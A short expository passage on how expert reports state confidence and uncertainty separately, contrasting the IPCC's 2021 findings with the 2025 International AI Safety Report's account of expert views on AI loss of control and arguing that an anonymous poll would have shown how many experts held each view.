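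A report can express confidence in one claim and uncertainty about another, as long as it states them separately so that uncertainty about the second doesn't cast doubt on the first. In 2021, the IPCC expressed high confidence that people are warming the climate and low confidence about how much Antarctic ice could raise sea levels.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report similarly described a broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time couldn't escape human control. It also reported the disagreement about the next several years that the Singapore Consensus later quoted, and included a third group, who thought a loss of control less likely but serious enough to deserve attention. An official could safely conclude that the risk wasn't immediate and that experts disagreed about what came next. But she couldn't tell whether each group had three people or forty, which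 an anonymous poll of the contributors would have shown.
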